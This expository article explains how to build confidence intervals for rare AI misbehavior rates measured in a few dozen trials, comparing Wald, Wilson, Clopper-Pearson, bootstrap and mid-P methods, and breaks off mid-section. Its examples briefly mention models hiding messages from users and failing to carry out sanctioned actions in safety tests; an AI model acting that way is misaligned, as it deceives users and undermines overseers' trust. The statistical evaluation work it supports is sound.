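# Confidence intervals for rare AI misbehavior measured in a few dozen trials

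## What does a result such as 3 of 40 say about a model's true rate?

Safety tests of AI models often produce small counts. For example, researchers might give a language model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by hiding a message from its user, in each of 40 runs and find that it does so in 3, a rate of 7.5%. Another 40 runs might well produce 1 case, or 6. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the model's true rate. For 3 of 40, the common methods give intervals of roughly 2% to 20%.

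A trial is one run of a model on a test scenario, and an event is a trial in which the misbehavior appeared. The observed rate is the number of events divided by the number of trials, here 3/40. The true rate is the probability that a trial of this kind shows the misbehavior. Testers can't observe the true rate directly. They could estimate it closely with many thousands of trials, but each trial costs money and someone has to label it, and the labels are sometimes wrong.

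### Why a repeat gives a different count

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A different draw early on changes the text that all later steps depend on. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming problems without changing any settings. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and one agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the problems across runs. The same randomness affects tests for misbehavior.

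Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even at temperature 0, identical runs still produce different text. The software should always take the most probable token at that setting, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests slightly alter the computed probabilities. As a result, the same agent still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several processors and batch sizes, these shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is close to certain.

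A single clean run proves little, even about a single prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They found many prompts for which this probability was above zero but below 1%.

The choice of scenarios also adds variation, since another team testing for the same misbehavior would write other prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of a test score has two parts that add together, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. In its worked example, the model answers each question once and its chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so randomness in the answers makes up two thirds of the variance. The split may be quite different for rare misbehavior, particularly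 if a few scenarios provoke it often and the rest almost never do.

### A true rate belongs to a stated test

A model's "true rate" depends on the prompts and settings as well as the model, and it can change substantially when any of them changes. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 alone reduced the coding agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest.

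Changes to the scenario can matter even more. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 features of 11 test environments and ran 23 models on them. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic almost never failed to send it unless the scenario included a conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans. With that conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which the researchers thought might have a benign explanation.

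The same researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their tests, and modified the tests until it appeared. This is reasonable for studying what triggers a behavior, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because it describes scenarios selected to produce the behavior. Anthropic similarly warns on its Alignment Science Blog that rates may differ between models partly because testers failed to find the setup most likely to bring out the failure in a particular model.

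When the 40 trials use 40 different scenarios, evaluators must also choose whether to estimate the rate for those scenarios or for the larger population they came from. Suppose that 3 of the scenarios always trigger the misbehavior and the other 37 never do. Every repeat of the test on those scenarios gives 3 of 40, so their rate is exactly 7.5%, with no sampling error. If the 40 were drawn at random from a larger population of scenarios, the rate in that population remains quite uncertain. Ye (2026) uses a similar extreme case to distinguish the two rates in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for accuracy scores in its *New Report* (2026) and asks evaluators to state which one they mean. The ordinary intervals suit the population rate but tend to be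 too wide for a fixed set of varied scenarios.

### The binomial model

The standard intervals for a count such as 3 of 40 rest on the binomial distribution. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k events in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ is the chance that k particular trials are all events, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that none of the other trials are. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are events, which is 9,880 for 3 events in 40 trials.

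The formula assumes that testers fixed the number of trials in advance instead of stopping once they had seen enough. It also assumes that every trial has the same probability p of being an event, and that the trials are independent, so that once p is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict another. Forty runs of a single prompt, with nothing carried over between runs, come close to meeting all three assumptions. Single runs on 40 scenarios drawn at random from a large stock also come close. Some scenarios may provoke the model more strongly than others, but before the draw, every trial has the same chance of being an event, which is the average over the stock. Five runs on each of eight scenarios usually aren't independent, because runs on the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

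If the true rate p is 7.5%, the formula gives a 23.3% probability of exactly 3 events. That is the highest probability any true rate gives this count, yet more than three quarters of such experiments would produce a different count. About 4% would produce no events, and nearly 8% would produce 6 or more, an observed rate of at least 15%.

The probability of exactly 3 events in 40 trials is 3.7% if the true rate is 2%, and also 3.7% if it is 18%, so the result is no reason to prefer one of these rates over the other. The same result is about six times as probable if the true rate is 7.5%. That is some evidence against 2% and 18%, but unusual counts do occur, so it does not rule out either rate.

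### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval uses a fixed rule to turn a result such as 3 of 40 into a range. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1934. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives his definition of a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is. The stated percentage, usually 95%, is the nominal level. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval actually contains the true rate.

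For counts, an interval's actual coverage seldom matches its stated confidence level exactly. Forty trials can produce only 41 possible counts, from 0 events to 40, so any fixed rule can produce at most 41 intervals. Coverage jumps when the true rate moves past the end of one of them. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that no rule can avoid these jumps without adding a random element.

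With the Wilson interval, a common method, a small change in the true rate can noticeably change coverage. If the true rate is 7.5%, the Wilson interval from 40 trials contains it whenever the count is 6 or lower, which happens in 97.2% of experiments. If the true rate is 7%, the interval for 6 events, which starts at 7.06%, just misses it, and coverage drops to 94.2%. Because coverage varies with the true rate, some methods keep it at 95% or above for every rate, while others let it fall somewhat below 95% at some rates in exchange for shorter intervals.

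A two-sided 95% interval can miss the true rate by being too low or too high, and most methods aim to split the permitted 5% error about equally between the two. When only the high side matters, as when a developer wants to claim that misbehavior is no more frequent than some limit, a one-sided upper bound can be used instead. It allows the full 5% error for true rates above the bound, so it is lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval at the same nominal level. For 3 of 40, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 18.3%, while its two-sided 95% interval extends to 20.4%. A reader who sees only "at most 18.3%, with 95% confidence" needs to know which kind of limit it is. Brown and colleagues note that the binomial distribution's skew distorts coverage more in one-sided intervals, so a method with good two-sided coverage may still have poor one-sided coverage.

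### How to read the 95%

The 95% Wilson interval for 3 of 40 runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common misreading the claim that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between the two limits of a particular interval. The true rate and both limits are fixed numbers, so that interval either contains the true rate or does not.

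Trained researchers also misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognized all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. Critics later questioned the questionnaire's design, but other studies with different questions also found frequent errors. For example, many researchers expect about 95% of repeat experiments to give an average inside the original 95% interval. In simulations, only about 83% do, because each repeat has its own sampling error in addition to the original's.

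Saying where the true rate probably lies also requires a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is the distribution of belief about the true rate before seeing the data. Two observers with different priors can reason correctly from the same data and reach different conclusions. Suppose that only two true rates are possible, 2% and 7.5%. An observer who considers them equally likely beforehand should, after seeing 3 of 40, give the 7.5% rate a probability of 86%. An observer who starts out thinking the 2% rate nine times as likely as the other, perhaps because similar models rarely misbehaved, should still give the 2% rate a probability of 59% after the same result.

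With a prior spread over all rates from 0 to 100%, the same calculation gives a credible interval. Anyone who accepts the prior can say, after seeing the data, that a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Its coverage, meaning how often such intervals contain the true rate in repeated experiments, has to be checked separately. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the coverage of both confidence intervals and credible intervals in simulated tests of language models, where they knew the true rate.

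### Four intervals for 3 of 40

Four methods recur in the literature on small counts. The Wald interval is the formula in most introductory textbooks. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are confidence intervals from 1927 and 1934, and the Jeffreys interval is a credible interval whose prior is meant to carry little information. With 3 events in 40 trials and a nominal level of 95%, two-sided, they give these limits:

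| Interval | Kind | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | confidence | −0.7% | 15.7% |
| Wilson | confidence | 2.6% | 19.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | confidence | 1.6% | 20.4% |
| Jeffreys | credible | 2.2% | 18.7% |

The Wald interval differs most from the others. Its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate, and its upper limit is three to five percentage points below the others. The remaining three intervals differ by about a percentage point at the lower end and less than two at the upper. Those differences are small compared with the width of any one of the intervals. The upper Wilson limit is nearly eight times the lower one, and the upper Clopper-Pearson limit is thirteen times the lower. Changing the formula will not settle whether this model misbehaves in 3% of trials or in 15%, because all four intervals include both rates.

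## Why does the textbook interval fail when a behavior is rare?

When 3 of 40 trials show the behavior, the Wald interval's lower limit is negative, though software can hide this by cutting the interval off at zero. A more serious fault is that when the true rate is low, a nominal 95% Wald interval misses it far more than 5% of the time. The formula is still common. Bowyer and colleagues list several recent works on language models that use or recommend it, including Miller's guide to error bars and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

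### From the normal curve to the formula

Each trial is scored 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the observed rate over n independent trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate. By the central limit theorem, the observed rate follows a normal distribution more closely as n grows. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so in about 95% of large experiments, the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

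The standard error depends on p, which testers don't know. The Wald interval uses the observed rate, written p̂, in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When 3 of 40 trials show the behavior, p̂ is 0.075 and the estimated standard error is √(0.075 × 0.925/40) = 0.0416. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.082, so the interval is 7.5% plus or minus 8.2 percentage points. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces the formula to Laplace in 1812. It is now called the Wald interval because it consists of all the rates that the Wald test would not reject at the 5% level.

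The lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of trials, a condition that Bowyer and colleagues give. For 40 trials the threshold is 8.8%, so 1, 2 or 3 events all produce a negative limit.

When the behavior never appears in 40 trials, p̂ is 0, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/40) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Read literally, this interval rules out any misbehavior, although 40 clean trials are compatible with a true rate of several percent. Four clean trials would give the same interval. On a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found some intervals that shrank to a single point and others that extended beyond the possible range.

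### Coverage at a true rate of 2%

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each trial, and many teams each run 40 trials. The table shows how often each count of misbehaviors occurs and whether its Wald interval contains 2%.

| Events in 40 trials | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 0% to 0% | no |
| 1 | 36.4% | −2.3% to 7.3% | yes |
| 2 | 14.5% | −1.8% to 11.8% | yes |
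| 3 | 3.7% | −0.7% to 15.7% | yes |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% to 19.3% | yes |
| 5 or more | 0.1% | starts at 2.3% or higher | no |

The interval contains the true rate when the count is between 1 and 4, which happens in 55.3% of experiments. Almost all of the failures occur when the count is 0.

The same argument limits the interval's coverage at any true rate above zero. The probability of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the interval always misses the true rate when that happens, so its coverage can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 40 trials, this maximum is 55.4% for a true rate of 2%, 33.1% for 1% and 3.9% for 0.1%. It reaches 95% only at a true rate of 7.2%. Brown and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of trials, coverage falls toward zero as the true rate does.

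### Three causes of the missing coverage

Zero counts account for only part of the Wald interval's poor coverage. If the true rate is 7.5%, only 4.4% of 40-trial experiments produce no events, but the 95% Wald interval misses the true rate 19.6% of the time.

The textbook interval fails largely because it estimates the standard error from the same noisy count as the rate. For rare events, when the observed rate is too low, the estimated standard error is too low as well, so the interval is short when it needs to be long. Suppose the true rate is 7.5%, which makes the real standard error 4.2 percentage points. A team that sees 1 event in 40 trials gets an observed rate of 2.5% and an estimated standard error of only 2.5 points, so its interval stops at 7.3%, just below the true rate. With the real standard error, the interval would reach 10.7%.

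If every team could use the real standard error and changed nothing else, coverage would rise from 80.4% to 97.2% at a true rate of 7.5%, and from 55.3% to 95.4% at a true rate of 2%. So in these two cases, nearly all the loss of coverage comes from putting p̂ in place of p, and the normal approximation by itself does little harm to total coverage. No team knows the real standard error, but the Wilson interval avoids the substitution in another way.

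The binomial distribution is skewed when the true rate is near zero. Most of its probability lies on a few small counts, with a long tail of larger ones and nothing below zero. At a true rate of 2%, the expected number of events in 40 trials is 0.8. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has 18% of its probability below zero.

A symmetric interval around the observed rate does not reflect this skew. After a low count, the true rate may well be several points above the observed rate, but it can't be far below it. Agresti and Coull attribute part of the interval's poor performance near zero to its use of the observed rate as the midpoint. For 3 of 40, the Wald and Wilson intervals have similar widths (16.3 and 17.3 points), but their midpoints are 7.5% and 11.2%. In *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found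 that the Wald interval is on average longer than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, except when the true rate is near 0 or 100%.

Simply widening the interval doesn't help much either. Agresti and Coull tried replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution, a standard correction for small samples. With 30 trials, average coverage across all true rates from 0 to 100% rose only from 87.5% to 88.6%. When there are zero events, the correction has no effect because the estimated standard error it multiplies is zero.

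The interval is also more often too low than too high. At a true rate of 7.5%, the whole interval lies below the true rate in 18.8% of experiments and above it in 0.9%. In a safety test, most of these errors therefore make the model look better behaved than it is.

The third cause is that counts are whole numbers, which makes coverage jump as the true rate changes. The interval for 1 event in 40 trials ends at 7.3%, so it contains a true rate of 7%, and coverage at that rate is 93.9%. At a true rate of 7.5%, the interval misses in every experiment with 1 event, and coverage drops to 80.4%. All methods for counts have such jumps, but these are large because the Wald limits are badly placed for small counts.

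### Why more trials don't steadily help

The central limit theorem guarantees that coverage approaches 95% as the number of trials grows, for any fixed true rate above zero, but coverage can drop along the way. Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5% and found that it climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592.

For a small count of k events in n trials, the upper Wald limit is close to (k + 1.96√k)/n, which is about 2.96/n for 1 event. That limit is slightly above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 trials and slightly below it at 592. Exactly 1 event occurs in about 15% of experiments of this size, and the intervals from these experiments all include the true rate at 591 trials but miss it at 592.

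Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, because counts of 0 and 1 become less likely as the number of trials grows. At 954 trials, the upper limit of the interval for 2 events falls below the true rate, and coverage drops to 85.2%. It drops again at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 trials, by less each time, but the last drop still takes it down to 89.8%.

The first big drop in coverage comes when the expected number of events reaches about 3, whatever the true rate. For a rate of 2%, coverage falls from 94.6% at 147 trials to 79.5% at 148. Testers can't reliably choose a number of trials that avoids such drops, because their location depends on the true rate, which the test is meant to find.

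The problem affects even common behaviors. Brown and colleagues found that at a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but falls to 91.9% with 40. Averaging coverage over many true rates hides these swings, and the average improves only slowly with sample size. Agresti and Coull calculated that the average over all rates from 0 to 100% is 90.1% with 50 trials and 92.2% with 100.

### Textbook sample-size rules

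Textbooks usually warn against using the Wald interval on small samples. Brown and colleagues found several different rules in 11 popular texts. One requires at least 5 expected events and 5 expected non-events, or 10 of each in stricter versions. Another applies the same thresholds to the observed counts. Others require only that n be "quite large", or at least 50 unless the true rate is very small.

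Testers can't check whether they meet a minimum of 5 expected events, because the expected number is the number of trials times the true rate, which is unknown. Even when the minimum is met, coverage can fall short. With 40 trials and a true rate of 12.5%, the expected number of events is exactly 5, but the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 88.3% of the time.

A rule of at least 5 expected events still allows coverage as low as 87%, however many trials testers run. Brown and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the lowest coverage that can occur when the expected number of events is at least some threshold γ and the number of trials, n, grows without limit. If the expected number stays fixed at γ as n grows, the binomial distribution approaches the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. For γ = 5, the Wald interval then contains the true rate only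 if the count is between 3 and 11, and a Poisson count with a mean of 5 falls in that range 87.0% of the time.

Raising the threshold to 10 helps only moderately. The same calculation gives 92.6% coverage at 10 expected events. At about 10.8, the upper limit of the interval for 6 observed events drops below the true rate, so coverage falls to 90.5%.

Rules about observed counts can at least be applied. A result of 3 of 40 fails the requirement of 5 observed events, which is a useful warning. But Brown and colleagues object that such a rule can't guarantee coverage, because coverage is an average over all the results a given true rate might produce, and the rule keeps only some of them. With a true rate of 2% and 40 trials, only about 1 experiment in 850 produces the 5 or more events needed to pass, and in all of those experiments the Wald interval lies entirely above 2%.

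### Resampling the data fails at zero events too

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. The analyst draws a new sample of 40 results at random from the original 40, putting each result back after drawing it, so some results may appear several times and others not at all. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and records the rate in each new sample. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the middle 95% of those rates as the interval.

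If 3 of 40 trials showed the behavior and we resample those trials with replacement, each draw has a 7.5% chance of picking an event, so the number of events in a new sample follows a binomial distribution with n = 40 and p = 7.5%. With enough resamples, the interval runs from 0% to 17.5%. Its limits can't be negative, but it is still calculated as though the observed rate were the true one.

If the original 40 trials contain no events, every bootstrap resample contains none, however many are drawn, and the interval is again 0% to 0%. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same problem in climate research, where the bootstrap fails when one of the estimated probabilities is zero. The paper also warns that the common workaround of discarding resamples with a zero estimate has no clear justification and may affect the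 interval's performance.

The bootstrap interval's coverage therefore has the same ceiling, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 2% with 40 trials, its coverage is 54.6%, slightly worse than the Wald interval's. In *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2024) calculated the coverage of bootstrap intervals exactly instead of by simulation. They confirmed an earlier proof that coverage for a proportion falls toward zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 100%, whatever the sample size or nominal level.

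Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, prevents the collapse by adding one artificial event and one artificial non-event before resampling. A result of 0 of 40 then becomes 1 of 42, and the percentile interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. Anglin tested the method on proportions between 50% and 95%, which by symmetry also covers event rates from 5% to 50%, and found coverage of at least 95% throughout. For a rarer behavior, with a true rate of 2% and 40 trials, an exact calculation gives 95.4% coverage, up from 54.6% without the two added results.

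## How do the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals find their limits?

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both come from inverting a test, which means testing possible values of the true rate one at a time. For example, 3 events might occur in 40 trials. The test rejects a rate of 15% if that result would be too unusual when the true rate is 15%. The interval consists of all the rates that the test does not reject, and its limits are the rates at which the test starts to reject.

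The true rate is one of the candidates, so the interval misses it only when the test wrongly rejects it. If that happens in 5% of experiments, the interval's coverage is 95%. If the test's real error rate is 8%, coverage is 92%.

The two methods use different tests. Wilson's relies on the normal curve, while the Clopper-Pearson test adds up exact binomial probabilities.

### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval also inverts a test, but for every candidate rate that test uses the standard error estimated from the observed rate. With misbehavior in 3 of 40 trials, the observed rate is 7.5% and its estimated standard error is 4.2 percentage points. A candidate of 18% is 10.5 points above the observed rate, or 2.5 standard errors, so the Wald test rejects it. But if the true rate were 18%, the standard error would be √(0.18 × 0.82/40), or 6.1 points, and the same gap would be only 1.7 standard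 errors, which is not especially unusual. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead.

His test keeps a candidate p if the observed rate p̂ lies within z standard errors of it, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At the limits of the interval, the two sides are equal. Squaring them removes the root:

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

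Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² = 0

For 3 of 40, p̂ is 0.075 and z²/n is 3.84/40 = 0.0960, so the equation is

1.0960p² − 0.2460p + 0.005625 = 0

The quadratic formula gives p = (0.2460 ± 0.1894)/2.1921. The two solutions are 0.0258 and 0.1986, so the interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%.

Solving the equation for any count k gives the closed formula:

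(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The interval extends 12.4 points above the observed rate but 4.9 points below it, because the standard error is 6.3 points at the upper limit and 2.5 at the lower. Neither limit can fall below 0% or above 100%. With no events, the lower limit is zero but the upper limit stays well above it, so the interval doesn't collapse to a point as the Wald interval does.

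Wilson's test computes the standard error from the candidate rate, so it uses the real standard error when the candidate is the true rate, even though nobody knows which candidate that is. The Wilson interval therefore has the same coverage as a Wald interval built with the real standard error, which is much better than the ordinary Wald interval's coverage.

### Why the center moves toward one half

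The first part of the formula, (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), is the interval's midpoint. At the 95% level, z² is 3.84, so the midpoint is the rate we would observe after adding 1.92 events and 1.92 non-events to the data. For 3 events in 40 trials, the midpoint is 4.92/43.84, or 11.2%. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, give a simpler version that adds four trials, two of them events.

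The midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. The weight on one half is 9% with 40 trials and about 1% with 400.

The added trials result from the algebra of solving for Wilson's limits, because the standard error grows as a candidate rate moves from zero toward one half. This growth makes the interval extend farther above a low observed rate than below it. The added trials aren't evidence about the model, and Wilson's method does not assume that the true rate is near 50%.

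### The Agresti-Coull interval

Agresti and Coull wanted an interval that students could compute almost as easily as the Wald interval, so they added two events and two non-events, then applied the Wald formula to the new counts. Three events in 40 trials become 5 in 44, and the interval runs from 2.0% to 20.7%.

Brown and colleagues gave the name Agresti-Coull to a version for any confidence level, which adds z²/2 events and z²/2 non-events. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ, it is

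p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

For 3 of 40 at the 95% level, this gives 1.9% to 20.6%. The midpoint is the same as Wilson's, but the interval is 1.4 percentage points wider.

The Agresti-Coull interval is wider than the Wilson interval because it uses a larger variance. Both formulas can be written as p̃ ± z × √(v/ñ), with different values of the variance v. In the Wilson formula, v is a weighted average of the variance at the observed rate (0.075 × 0.925 = 0.069) and the variance at one half (0.25). The weights are 91% and 9%, which gives 0.085. The Agresti-Coull formula averages the rates first and then takes the variance at the result, which is 0.112 × 0.888 = 0.100. Because the curve p(1 − p) bends downward, the variance at an average rate is never smaller than the average of the variances. The Agresti-Coull interval therefore always contains the Wilson interval.

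The wider interval is more conservative when the true rate is low. With 40 trials and a true rate of 2%, its coverage is 99.2%, well above the intended 95%. Like the Wald formula, it can also give an impossible negative lower limit, as it does after 0 or 1 events in 40 trials.

### Wilson's weak spot at very low rates

The Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply at some very low true rates. After 1 event in 40 trials, its lower limit is 0.443%. If the true rate is 0.44%, the interval contains it only when there are no events, because any event makes the interval start too high. Coverage is therefore only 83.8%, the probability of seeing no events. At a true rate of 0.45%, the interval after 1 event also contains the true rate, and coverage jumps to 98.6%.

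More trials move the drop in coverage to a lower true rate but don't remove it. For large n, Wilson's lower limit after 1 event is close to 0.1765/n. At a true rate just below that, the expected number of events is about 0.1765, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1765), or 0.838. Brown and colleagues give this as the limiting coverage of the 95% interval, and 0.889 for the 99% interval.

The drops in coverage become smaller as the true rate rises. With 40 trials, coverage is 89.5% when the true rate is just below 1.38%, the lower limit for 2 events, and 91.6% when it is just below 2.58%, the lower limit for 3 events. In large samples with at least 5 expected events, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage is 93.6%, compared with 87.0% for the Wald interval.

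At these low rates, the Wilson interval's errors make the model look worse than it is, whereas most of the Wald interval's errors make it look better. A developer might still object to a lower limit of 0.44% after one event in 40 trials, because a model with a true rate of 0.2% would produce at least one event in about 8% of 40-trial tests.

The lower limit after one event is too high because the normal curve is a poor description of such small counts. Brown and colleagues repair it with the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when events are rare. For a count of x, they replace Wilson's lower limit with λ/n, where λ solves

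e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + … + λ^(x−1)/(x − 1)!) = 0.95

The left side is the probability of fewer than x events when λ are expected. For x = 1, the equation is e^(−λ) = 0.95, so λ is 0.051 and the lower limit for 1 of 40 falls from 0.44% to 0.13%. For x = 2, λ is 0.355 and the lower limit for 2 of 40 falls from 1.38% to 0.89%.

The repair allows the full 5% error on one side. This is reasonable when the true rate is very low, because the interval can't lie entirely below that rate. Even after no events in 40 trials, the interval extends up to 8.8%.

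With fewer than 50 trials, the repair applies only to counts of 1 and 2, so the interval for 3 of 40 doesn't change. With 51 to about 100 trials, it also applies to a count of 3. In the discussion printed with the article, Agresti and Coull pointed out that other corrections near zero might work as well. Brown and colleagues agreed that their choice was somewhat ad hoc, but defended using a Poisson approximation where it is clearly more accurate than a normal one.

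George Casella, another discussant, suggested a continuity correction, which widens the range of accepted counts by half an event on each side before solving for the limits. For 3 of 40, the corrected Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 21.5%. It is wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval, and there is no proof that its coverage stays above 95%. Brown and colleagues rejected the idea on similar grounds.

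### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson test avoids approximations and uses the binomial distribution itself. It rejects a candidate as too low if a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%. It rejects a candidate as too high if a count at least as low would have a probability below 2.5%. Writing X for the number of events in a repeat of the test, the two limits for 3 of 40 solve these equations:

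P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025 at the lower limit

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025 at the upper limit

Written out, the equation for the upper limit is

(1 − p)⁴⁰ + 40p(1 − p)³⁹ + 780p²(1 − p)³⁸ + 9,880p³(1 − p)³⁷ = 0.025

The four terms are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 events. No simple formula gives p, but trial and error works because the sum falls steadily as p rises. The sum is 13.0% when p is 15%, 2.8% when p is 20% and 2.0% when p is 21%. It reaches 2.5% when p is 20.4%, which is the upper limit.

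For the lower limit, 3 or more events means anything except 0, 1 or 2, so the equation is

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ − 40p(1 − p)³⁹ − 780p²(1 − p)³⁸ = 0.025

The left side is 0.7% at a candidate rate of 1% and 4.6% at 2%. It equals 2.5% at 1.57%, which is the lower limit, and the full interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4%. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the method and included charts for reading off the limits.

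Software usually gets the same limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters that set the shape. To see the connection, imagine drawing 40 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each has a probability p of falling below p, so the number that do is binomial. At least 3 of them fall below p exactly when the third smallest does, and the third smallest of 40 such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 38. The lower limit is therefore the point that cuts off the bottom 2.5% of that distribution. In general, with B(q; a, b) for the point below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies, the limits are

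lower = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

For 3 events in 40 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson limits are the beta quantiles B(0.025; 3, 38) = 1.57% and B(0.975; 4, 37) = 20.39%. The lower limit is zero when there are no events, and the upper limit is 100% when the event occurs in every trial.

### Why its coverage never falls below 95%

When the true rate is p, the Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely below p only if the count is so low that the probability of getting that count or a lower one is less than 2.5%. Let c be the highest count for which this holds. The interval is too low exactly when the count is c or less, which has a probability below 2.5%. If even a count of zero has a probability of 2.5% or more, the interval can never be too low. The same argument applied to high counts shows that the interval lies entirely above p less than 2.5% of the time. The total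 error is therefore below 5% for every true rate and every number of trials.

People often call the interval "exact" for this reason, but its coverage is not exactly 95%. Counts are whole numbers, so the probability of error on either side is rarely close to 2.5%. If the true rate is 7.5%, the probability of 7 or more events in 40 trials is 2.8%, slightly above the 2.5% limit, so the test can't reject 7.5% after 7 events. It rejects 7.5% only after 8 or more events, which has a probability of 0.9%. On the low side, even zero events has a probability of 4.4%, so the test never rejects 7.5% for a low count. The total probability of error is therefore 0.9% rather than the permitted 5%, and coverage is 99.1%.

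A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is allowed up to a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below the true rate, but this error cannot occur when the behavior is rare enough. With 40 trials, the interval for zero events extends to 8.8%, so no interval can lie entirely below a true rate of, say, 5%. Coverage is therefore above 97.5% for every true rate under 8.8%. Cousins and colleagues cite a result by Angus and Schafer that, for very small samples, coverage is at least this high at every true rate. For 95% intervals, this applies to tests of 5 trials or fewer.

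The guarantee makes the Clopper-Pearson interval wider. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows that in large samples it is on average wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n, whatever the true rate or confidence level. That would be 2.5 percentage points for 40 trials, though the difference is 1.5 points when 3 of the 40 show misbehavior. Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage is worth the extra width.

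### The mid-P interval

The Clopper-Pearson test counts the full probability of the observed result in both tails. At a candidate rate of 20.4%, for example, P(X ≤ 3) includes all of the probability of exactly 3 events. In 1961 H. O. Lancaster suggested counting only half of it, a change now known as mid-P. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* sets out the resulting equations beside the Clopper-Pearson ones. For 3 of 40 they are

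P(X > 3) + ½P(X = 3) = 0.025 at the lower limit

P(X < 3) + ½P(X = 3) = 0.025 at the upper limit

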